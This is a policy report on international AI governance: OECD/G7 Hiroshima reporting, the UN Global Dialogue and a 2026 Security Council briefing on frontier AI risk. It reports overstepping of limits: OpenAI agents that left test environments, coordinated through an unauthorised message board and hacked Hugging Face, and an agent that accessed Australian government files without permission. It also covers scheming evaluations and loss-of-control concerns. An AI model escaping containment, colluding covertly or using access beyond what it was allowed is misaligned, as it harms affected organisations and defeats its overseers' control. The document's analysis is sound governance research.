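OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed in both years. Meta and xAI are not on the list. Companies can file only from a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China does neither, so Chinese developers cannot file. More reports from transport operators and consultancies will do little to fill these gaps. But now that the OECD has separated the roles, it could ask model developers harder questions without driving smaller companies away.

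### What OpenAI disclosed in 2025

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the longer reports, at 30 pages. It explains how OpenAI rates what each model can do in several risk categories under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harm. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level, and before it further develops one that reaches the "Critical" level. The tests cover chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and models' ability to act autonomously.

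OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the UK and US safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo tested o1 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months before its release. Only staff whose roles require it can access unreleased model weights, and an independent auditor reviews the company's security at least once a year.

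But the sections on risk, security, transparency and governance give readers little help in judging whether these measures work. In those sections, OpenAI did not explain what a model must be able to do to count as High or Critical, how any of its models had scored, or what METR and Apollo had found. It gave no example of a test that had delayed or changed a release. It said that a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft reviews launches "in certain circumstances", but did not specify them. Some of the missing information is in other documents that OpenAI wrote and linked to, such as the system cards it publishes with major models.

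Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers the reader to the company's own Transparency Hub in nearly every answer. Anthropic can revise the hub at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company claimed in April 2025. On the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page, a single practice can count towards the Hiroshima code, the pledges companies made in Seoul and two other pledges at once. This saves work but makes it hard to tell what the Hiroshima code added.

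These two reports are fairly typical. Bogen and colleagues found that companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results, and often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, although they could have given more. Reporting still had some value inside companies, where it could help staff find gaps in their policies and settle who was responsible for what.

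### Principles, partners and incidents

The OECD's AI Principles, set out in a 2019 Recommendation, predate the Hiroshima Process. They cover subjects including human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. In 2024, members added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is close to the concern about loss of control raised at Bletchley, although the Principles apply to all kinds of AI. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to them, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have done so. The G20 drew on the Principles in 2019, so China, India and Russia accepted similar wording without adhering to the OECD text.

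The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a separate initiative, led by Canada and France, to connect governments with experts. It merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. Its non-OECD members, including Brazil, India, Senegal and Serbia, now take part on equal terms with OECD countries. According to the OECD, governments at a ministerial meeting of the Partnership listed as priorities better data on computing capacity, continued analysis of AI agents and wider participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework.

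The OECD's work on incidents gets less attention but may prove more useful. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, a model's escape from its test environment is a hazard if engineers stop the model before it affects anyone.

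*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) refers to a case in which OpenAI's testing of unreleased models led to a breach of internal data and credentials at Hugging Face. This would probably be an incident under the OECD's definition. OpenAI had described restricted, monitored environments for testing unreleased models in its 2025 report, but readers had no way to know how well such environments would contain later models.

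Without shared definitions, one government might record a breach like this as a cybersecurity failure and another might not record it at all. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts worried that differences in method between jurisdictions would make incident reports hard to assess together. A country with no frontier developer can still use the OECD's categories to record what AI systems do within its borders, without needing a company's permission.

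### The G7 summit at Évian

France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June 2026. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, along with several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call this move unprecedented. The leaders met technology executives over a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in the summit's discussions as partner countries.

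The leaders adopted nine declarations. In one, they called for a safer digital space for minors and made commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Their other discussions of AI were mostly about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. None of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima Process, although the OECD had launched version 2.0 in the same country less than three weeks earlier.

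The Process continued despite this omission. Because the OECD has a permanent staff, it could keep publishing reports through the autumn. But the companies take part voluntarily, partly for the prestige of a G7 project, and they may lose interest if the leaders do. The United States will hold the presidency in 2027, and its government has rejected global governance of AI, so a strong endorsement is unlikely that year.

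Évian also showed that leaders can question frontier developers' executives directly over lunch, rather than through a written form. Leaders may learn things this way that no company would publish, but the public has no record of the answers, and the partner countries are not assured of an invitation next year.

### What non-members can gain

Governments outside the G7 can take part in several ways, including through the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. By January 2026, its members were 57 countries and one region that supported the Process's principles, according to Bogen and colleagues. A separate Partners' Community of 27 international organisations and companies helps these governments and encourages developers to file reports. The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo in March 2026 and adopted an action plan for the year (*Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center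 for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group in the Partners' Community).

The table is a rough assessment of each route against the four degrees of inclusion.

| Route | Being present | Setting the agenda | Shaping the text | Applying or checking a standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends Group | Yes, at its own meetings | Partly, through its action plan | Not the 2023 texts, which the G7 wrote | Some practical support; no special access to developers |
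| Adherence to the AI Principles | Some OECD discussions | Little | Little; the OECD Council adopts the text | Its companies may file reports; shared definitions |
| Global Partnership on AI | Yes, on equal terms | Yes, within the Partnership | Its own plans and statements, not OECD Recommendations | Its companies may file reports; shared data and research |
| G7 partner invitation | One summit at a time | Only if the host consults | No formal say | None |

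Of the four routes, the Partnership offers the most, but few developing countries belong to it. The Friends Group is much larger but offers less. Joining it does not make a country's companies eligible to file a report, because the country must belong to the OECD or the Partnership, or adhere to the Recommendation. Infosys, for example, can file because India is in the Partnership. None of the four routes gives a government the means to check whether a developer's answers are true, but the framework doesn't give G7 members this either.

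### Rules that others wrote

Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that the principles of the OECD and the Global Partnership are gaining influence without most countries of the "Global Majority", their term for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have faced economic marginalisation. They fear that this will deepen inequalities and lead to rules that don't suit local conditions. The African Union's AI strategy, for example, includes environmental damage and the erosion of African values and knowledge among its main categories of risk.

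For now, the objection applies better to the Principles than to the reporting framework, which commits companies rather than governments. That could change if Friends Group governments count a company's report in its favour when they award contracts, as Bogen and colleagues suggest they could. A software firm from a country whose companies are not allowed to report would then be at a disadvantage, even in its own government's tenders, because of a form that its government did not help to write. The simplest remedy would be to let companies from every Friends Group country submit reports.

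Supporters of the small group can reply that the G7 and the OECD went from a summit announcement to a working framework in less than two years, and had revised it by the time the UN Dialogue first met in July 2026. An article on the OECD's website argues that the common template creates a baseline of accountability and can inform later standards. The reports are free to read, so officials in Bangladesh or Senegal can see the same answers as officials in Japan. The OECD's incident definitions are not binding, and a government can adapt them much faster than it could negotiate new ones with 192 others.

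This defence works well for the incident definitions, which are specific enough to use and open to everyone, but less well for the reporting framework. A small group should be able to agree on demanding questions, such as what a model must do before its developer will stop, or what outside testers found. The G7 and the OECD left those questions out, and a much larger group might well have agreed on the ones they included.

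## How does the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance work?

All governments outside the G7 and the OECD can take part in the UN Dialogue, which meets once a year for at most two days and cannot make rules. The two diplomats who chaired the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, wrote a summary of it, and governments did not negotiate a text. The summary lists four points on which the chairs saw agreement emerging, but the safety of AI systems is not one of them.

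### From two resolutions to a dialogue

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in general, a text drafted under US leadership on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Member states encouraged one another to test systems and reduce their risks before use, and to avoid systems that cannot comply with human rights law. On 1 July 2024, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, led by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Each of the two leading AI powers allowed the other's resolution to pass without a vote. Neither resolution treats frontier AI as a separate subject.

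In September 2024, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, for which Chesterman had worked, published its final report. The members proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a fund for capacity-building and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not recommend an international AI agency, but thought states might eventually need a body with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious.

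Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future, agreeing to set up the panel and the dialogue. Most of its other provisions on AI deal with compatible technical standards and help for developing countries, and governments asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways of paying for that help. They left the design of the two bodies to negotiators in New York, who worked from January to August 2025, led by Spain and Costa Rica. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

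### What resolution 79/325 permits and excludes

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) lists seven subjects for the Dialogue. The first is the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. The others are capacity gaps, AI's effects on society and the economy, the compatibility of different countries' approaches, human rights, transparency and human oversight, and open-source AI. The stated purpose of the discussions is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The resolution does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic harm, but a delegate could use the safety or oversight subjects to discuss models escaping human control.

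The Assembly ruled out only one subject, military AI. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators made this limit explicit in a draft of 24 June 2025. The limit is awkward for frontier models because an army and a civilian company can use the same one. Delegates may discuss a criminal group that uses a model to attack a power grid, but not an army that does the same. Secretary-General António Guterres still renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva session, as Tanner and colleagues report.

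The Assembly also requires the Secretariat to support the Dialogue "within existing resources", and travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. No developer has to attend, answer questions or hand over information.

### Who prepared the first session

The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. For 2026, Annalena Baerbock chose the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. The co-chairs decide the main topics and write the summary, which gives them a good deal of influence over what the Dialogue appears to have concluded.

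They spent the first half of 2026 consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, online and in regional meetings. The consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In over 500 of them, respondents asked for the process to continue after July. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

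More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an article by Aneja and Gupta (2026) for the Global Network Initiative. Aneja and Gupta also credit the organisers with asking people what the Dialogue could offer that existing meetings did not, rather than assuming it was needed.

López and Tammsaar combined the seven subjects into four themes: opportunities, divides, safety and human rights. Each theme had its own session, and the organisers invited governments and other groups to apply to co-chair one. After an opening discussion, registered speakers could make remarks, which the co-chairs could draw on for their summary.

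### Two days in Geneva

The first morning began with an opening ceremony and an hour on the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel, before governments began their statements. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allowed two hours for these, and the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* allowed another 90 minutes the next day. If all 163 delegations had spoken, each would have had about 77 seconds. The sessions on opportunities and divides ran at the same time on the first afternoon, so a government with only one official there had to choose between them.

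Accounts of attendance differ:

| Source | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|
| CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* | 163 | Over 3,000, including more than 60 ministers |
| EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) | Nearly 170 | Over 4,200 |
| EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* | More than 170 | Over 4,200 |

The higher figures may count everyone who registered and the lower ones only those who attended, but none of the three accounts explains its method. The UN's website also gives 163 countries. By any of these counts, the meeting was far more representative than any AI summit, although 20 to 30 UN members seem to have sent nobody.

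Guterres made the clearest proposal on frontier safety. According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired the session on safety, recalled on the second day that he had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. This would mean agreeing on what a developer must show before others can trust its model, and how others could check it. His proposal is much closer to the Seoul ministers' plans than to anything in the New Delhi declaration.

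Tanner and colleagues report that Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, talked about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. She ranked much lower than the ministers who came from other countries, but Aneja and Gupta are wrong to describe the United States as absent.

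The last working session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", was about how the UN's work could complement other initiatives. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, says this approach cannot counter American and Chinese dominance of the technology but could help other countries strengthen their collective position. Those countries could, for example, link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines.

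### What the co-chairs' summary says about safety

The co-chairs, López and Tammsaar, published their summary in September 2026. Governments did not have to approve its wording, so they don't have to act on it, and a state that dislikes a passage can point out that it never agreed to it. But this also meant that the co-chairs could have included a sentence on frontier models that a few determined delegations could have blocked in a negotiated text.

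Under resolution 79/325, the co-chairs of the 2027 session must take the summary into account when they consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. A subject that is prominent in the summary therefore has an advantage in those consultations.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". They roughly match the four themes:

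| Theme in Geneva | Subjects from the resolution | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access |
| AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, data and models | Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment and cooperation |
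| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems; compatible approaches to governance | Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need "inclusive and interoperable approaches" |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights matter throughout AI's life cycle, especially the protection of children |

The third row matters most for frontier safety. Its theme combined safe systems with compatible rules, but only compatible rules made it into the areas of convergence. The four areas do not include testing, dangerous capabilities, loss of control, the duties of frontier developers or Guterres's common baselines. The only specific harms they cover are those to children.

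Civil society groups had asked for much more. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoria on certain systems, including any that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted a precautionary approach to be the baseline for AI development.

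The omission does not prove that delegates ignored safety, since it had its own session and a list of agreements leaves out whatever people still dispute. The co-chairs also noted that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). But safety was not a marginal concern in the consultations, and almost nobody in Geneva would have objected to a general sentence in favour of safe AI. The co-chairs probably found too little common ground to say anything more specific. The EJIL: Talk! article by three legal scholars supports this reading, as it found that participants' statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

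### Was it more than speeches?

In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, warned against reducing the session to two days of scripted national statements. The thematic sessions were meant to avoid this, but even in those, speakers had to register in advance. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts at a Brookings event later in July thought the discussion had stayed abstract. Others called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence the direction of AI governance.

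The co-chairs had answered some of this criticism on the first day. In the press conference recorded in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, López agreed that people wanted more than speeches and mentioned the AI Partnership Hub, a platform where governments and organisations can list projects that others might join. Tammsaar said that the Assembly had allowed them only two days and that the discussion had to start somewhere.

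UN agencies also launched an expanded AI Resource Hub, a catalogue of the UN's own AI work. They had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN system, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body. A ministry looking for training could find the catalogue useful, but neither hub helps a government judge whether a frontier model is safe.

The five civil society coalitions were unhappy with how the organisers had handled speakers. They asked the secretariat to confirm speakers explicitly once they were on the list, to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and to explain more clearly the roles of the co-chairs of the Dialogue and of each theme. They also found few opportunities for governments and other participants to talk directly. Most of these problems are easy to fix before the next session, but the coalitions did praise López and Tammsaar for bringing in a wide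 range of groups.

The lack of follow-up is harder to fix. Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, argue that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures by frontier companies and enforceable red lines. They also complain that participants seldom examined these companies' responsibility for building increasingly powerful and potentially harmful systems.

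Baerbock answered the general worry about slowness by saying that nobody has to wait for all 193 states to agree. As an example, she said India's objections had quickly led to the removal of a feature of the chatbot Grok that undressed women and girls in photographs. This is a good argument for national regulation but a weak one for the Dialogue, because India acted without the UN.

Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, makes a better case for the UN in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, conceding that the UN is imperfect but arguing that no other body has the same international reach. In its press release, the UN went further and promised that developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes". That overstated their influence, because the only outcome was a summary that two people wrote.

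The complaint about enforcement is accurate, but the limit comes from what governments were willing to create. Aneja and Gupta's point about companies is more useful, because the co-chairs could act on it under the present mandate. Transparency and accountability are already among the seven subjects. A future session could focus on one narrow question, such as which test results a frontier developer should share with governments that cannot test its models themselves.

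### New York in 2027, and after

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, so it is familiar with strong language on frontier risk.

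The new co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors because, besides running the session, they must get governments to agree on the common understandings, the first text that states will negotiate through the Dialogue. The resolution does not specify how long or detailed the text should be, whether it must cover safety, or what happens if governments cannot agree. If the co-chairs start from the four areas of convergence, someone will have to propose adding frontier safety, and in a negotiation by consensus any government could resist.

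The common understandings will feed into the Assembly's high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place it in May 2027, at the same time as the Dialogue, but the Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027. The later date fits the resolution, which puts the review in the Assembly's 82nd session, due to open that month. A September review leaves governments about four months after the New York session to argue over what the co-chairs produce.

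It is unclear whether there will be a third Dialogue. The resolution provides for an annual meeting that alternates between Geneva and New York, but it sets out arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. The Assembly "may" decide during the review whether to continue. The experts at the Brookings event took this to mean the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session. A supporter could argue that an annual meeting continues until the Assembly ends it, though it would be hard to organise one without co-chairs, a venue or a budget.

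The same experts doubted that the Assembly's autumn 2026 session would make much substantive progress on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems. In mid-November, the Center on International Cooperation still treated the Dialogue's future beyond its current mandate as undecided. Guterres, who has championed the Dialogue, leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a new Secretary-General will be in office when governments decide whether to keep it.

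## What happens when the Security Council takes up frontier AI risk?

Unlike the UN Dialogue, the Security Council can bind every UN member state, but it has only discussed frontier AI so far. The most significant discussion was on 23 September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council's members that people could lose control of advanced AI. France had called the meeting and wanted governments to write common rules. The United States, which can veto any binding decision, opposed that.

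### What a Council meeting can do

The Council's job is to maintain international peace and security. If it decides that something threatens the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision. The ten elected members serve for two years.

Permanent members can't veto the choice of subject. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president can usually get the Council to discuss whatever it considers urgent. In a briefing, invited speakers address the Council, the members reply with statements, and the meeting normally ends without a decision.

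A General Assembly process is slower than a Security Council meeting but has more lasting results, as the UN Dialogue's mandate shows. France arranged its Council meeting within about two months of the incident that prompted it, but nothing obliges later Council presidents to return to the subject.

The Council can also discuss military AI, which the Assembly excluded from the UN Dialogue. This difference showed in September 2025, when the Assembly met to launch the Dialogue a day after the Council debated AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that the Assembly's meeting left out military AI and dealt with AI's social, economic and scientific effects.

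### From AI in general to frontier systems

The UK convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, and the US convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that in 2023 China said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the US warned against using it to censor or repress people.

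The 2024 meeting covered peacekeeping, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the AI divide. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told members there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk. He added that they could not really reason or plan, though he expected dramatic progress over the next decade. His claim about reasoning and planning described the models of 2024 and is now outdated. Less than two years later, AI agents coordinated an attack on a company, which requires some planning, although it does not show that AI threatens humanity's survival.

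On 24 September 2025, South Korea held an open debate, in which states outside the Council can also ask to speak. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, warned of misuse, concentrated power and the loss of human control. In the UN's transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he also calls for better ways to verify agreements on AI, because countries that distrust one another will need to check compliance. But few other speakers focused on frontier models. Guterres chose four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and the gap in AI capacity.

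| Meeting | Convened by | Main subject | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | UK | Risks of AI in general | Warned against censorship and repression |
| December 2024 | US | AI's benefits and dangers for peace and security | Favoured global consensus; promoted a network of safety institutes |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Responsible use of AI under international law | Rejected "centralized control" by international bodies |
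| September 2026 | France | Safety of frontier AI, including loss of control | Warned against a drift "toward global governance" |

Four of the Council's fifteen members tried to continue the discussion after the 2025 debate. On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI's promise for peace and the risks of using it irresponsibly (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

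### The incidents that prompted the 2026 meeting

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, told reporters that France had called the meeting because some models had escaped control that summer and entered technology companies' systems. According to *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, France asked members to consider what dangers rapid progress posed to peace, who should respond to them, which diplomatic measures could contain them, and how anyone could test and verify models as fast as developers improved them.

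The main incident was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform. The UN Scientific Panel had described the attack in a brief shortly before the Council met.

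On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics. The agent reached both public and non-public files in June, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Neither incident resembles the wars and coups that the Council usually discusses. But the Australian case is a matter for diplomacy, because an American company's software accessed another government's files without permission and the public learned of it about three months later. Australia was not on the Council, and Albanese made his announcement to journalists.

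### What the briefers asked for

Four people briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, Amodei said misuse and loss of control were serious enough to concern the Council, not just economy or technology ministries. He thought poorly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required.

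He then made three suggestions, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Governments could start with narrow agreements that every state can support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They could also build evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, and agree on common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents.

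Altman worried about concentrated power as well as loss of control. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its view of the world on others. He wanted accountable governments to shape standards for capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. His position was uncomfortable because his own company's agents had caused both of the incidents under discussion.

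Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and went further than the executives by proposing licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licensing authority can refuse permission, whereas a testing standard alone lets the developer decide whether to proceed.

Delangue, whose company had been the victim, was the least alarmed. He wanted more transparency and stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but argued that the biggest danger was "asymmetry", with attackers and defenders unequally equipped and a handful of companies or countries far ahead of all the others. He complained that science-fiction imagery frightens the public and leads to bad decisions. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Delangue has an interest in this argument because his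 company depends on open models, but the case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders.

### How the permanent members replied

France argued that AI falls within the Council's competence because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council already deals with weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, so a technology that helps more people cause that kind of harm would fall within its remit. This argument is stronger for misuse than for loss of control, where there may be no hostile state or group to act against. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and urged countries to write rules together within the UN.

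Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He argued that governments could not govern technology they did not understand, so the Council and similar bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. He also said rapid progress was no reason to pause.

This has some merit, because a country that cannot assess a model will struggle to enforce any rule about it. But domestic expertise alone would not have stopped an American company's agent from entering an Australian database. The American tone had changed a little since 2025, when the US told the Council that a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" was a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Kratsios's reported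 remarks in 2026 were mostly about who should make the rules.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for continued improvement of regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for giving development and security equal weight. Of these proposals, emergency response comes closest to what the companies wanted, because governments must know about an incident before they can respond to it together.

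Russia's deputy ambassador said that controls should be national and that any dialogue should be inclusive, consensual and between governments, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, Xinhua. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took nearly the opposite view to Washington's, saying that the public would get AI's real benefits only with regulation in place. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

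### The elected members from developing countries

The Xinhua report gives the positions of all five permanent members but none of the ten elected members, seven of which were developing countries: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A seat gives these countries the right to speak, but the international press had come to cover the executives and the great powers.

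Three of them also had seats in 2025 and gave their views in that year's debate. Pakistan's defence minister said that AI makes it easier to use force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI, with transparency and equal access. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", particularly in Africa.

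Two African members that have since left the Council were just as concerned about power. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, and that the continent would not be a "lab rat". Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm from concentrating power in a few countries and companies. *AI's double-edged sword*, from WSOC-TV, reports that he also wanted the Council to promote safeguards that keep people in control of military AI.

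The UN's summary of that debate records nothing from these countries about loss of control over frontier models. Their main complaint was that a handful of companies and states hold too much power, which is close to what Altman and Delangue told the Council a year later. A proposal that addressed both loss of control and concentration of power might appeal to these countries more than one that addressed only loss of control.

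### AI in the General Debate

The 2026 meeting took place during the General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders in the General Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, compared with five delegations that mentioned it four years earlier, shortly before the release of ChatGPT.

Most governments now think AI is worth some of their limited speaking time. The count doesn't show how many were worried about frontier systems, because a sentence about AI in schools counts as much as a warning about biological weapons. However, the UN reported that control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes. Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control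 the technology in his speech.

### Is the Council the right place?

Supporters of Council action can point to its record on other threats. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, it adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to act against the financing of terrorism. In 2004, resolution 1540 required states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be a modest extension of resolution 1540. Common testing standards would be much harder for the Council to set, because they need technical detail and frequent revision, and it has no staff who test models.

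The Council also attracts people who might ignore a longer process. Executives of two leading developers accepted an invitation to speak to ministers there, although they had no legal duty to attend.

The main objection is that few countries get to decide. At any one time, 178 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on the Council, and its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out. The 2026 briefing was the Council's most focused discussion of frontier safety, but its format allowed even fewer countries to speak than the 2025 open debate did. A resolution requiring governments to supervise frontier developers would mainly affect the United States and China, and either could veto it. After Kratsios's speech, an American veto of any broad resolution looks close to certain.

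Russia has long made a different objection, that Council work on AI would duplicate other UN work, such as that of the expert group on autonomous weapons and the Assembly's new mechanism on cybersecurity. In 2024, it opposed the Council treating AI as a separate subject at all. The point about duplication is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, but neither body was set up to deal with a civilian developer losing control of a model during testing.

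Slovenia suggested in 2025 that the Council should receive regular briefings on how AI affects peace and security. These would not bind anyone, but they would let members discuss AI without waiting for a sympathetic Council president or another serious incident. Members find it difficult to agree on even a few words. Before the anniversary meeting on terrorism on 11 September 2026, talks over a statement were tense, partly because of its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

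At the Council's next high-level debate on technology, on 24 November, Guterres spoke mostly about autonomous weapons, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*). He also said that developing countries have had little influence over technologies that will shape their economies.

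## Where do governments without frontier developers get their evidence?

Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand, and almost every UN member is in that position. Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the UN Dialogue, said in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, which leaves the others "with a lot of questions". Most governments depend for evidence on what developers publish, what a few better-equipped governments pass on, and two international groups of scientists who review existing research. These sources provide fairly good evidence of what frontier models can do in general, but much weaker evidence of whether a particular new model is safe.

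The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Scientific Panel, found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Nobody checks AI models independently the way regulators check medicines and aircraft.

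Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot give a beginner useful help in making a pathogen. To check the claim, an official needs to know what the testers asked, whether they switched off the model's safeguards, and how hard they tried to get a dangerous answer, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave up early. An official who lacks these details, or a colleague who can interpret them, has to rely on the developer's word.

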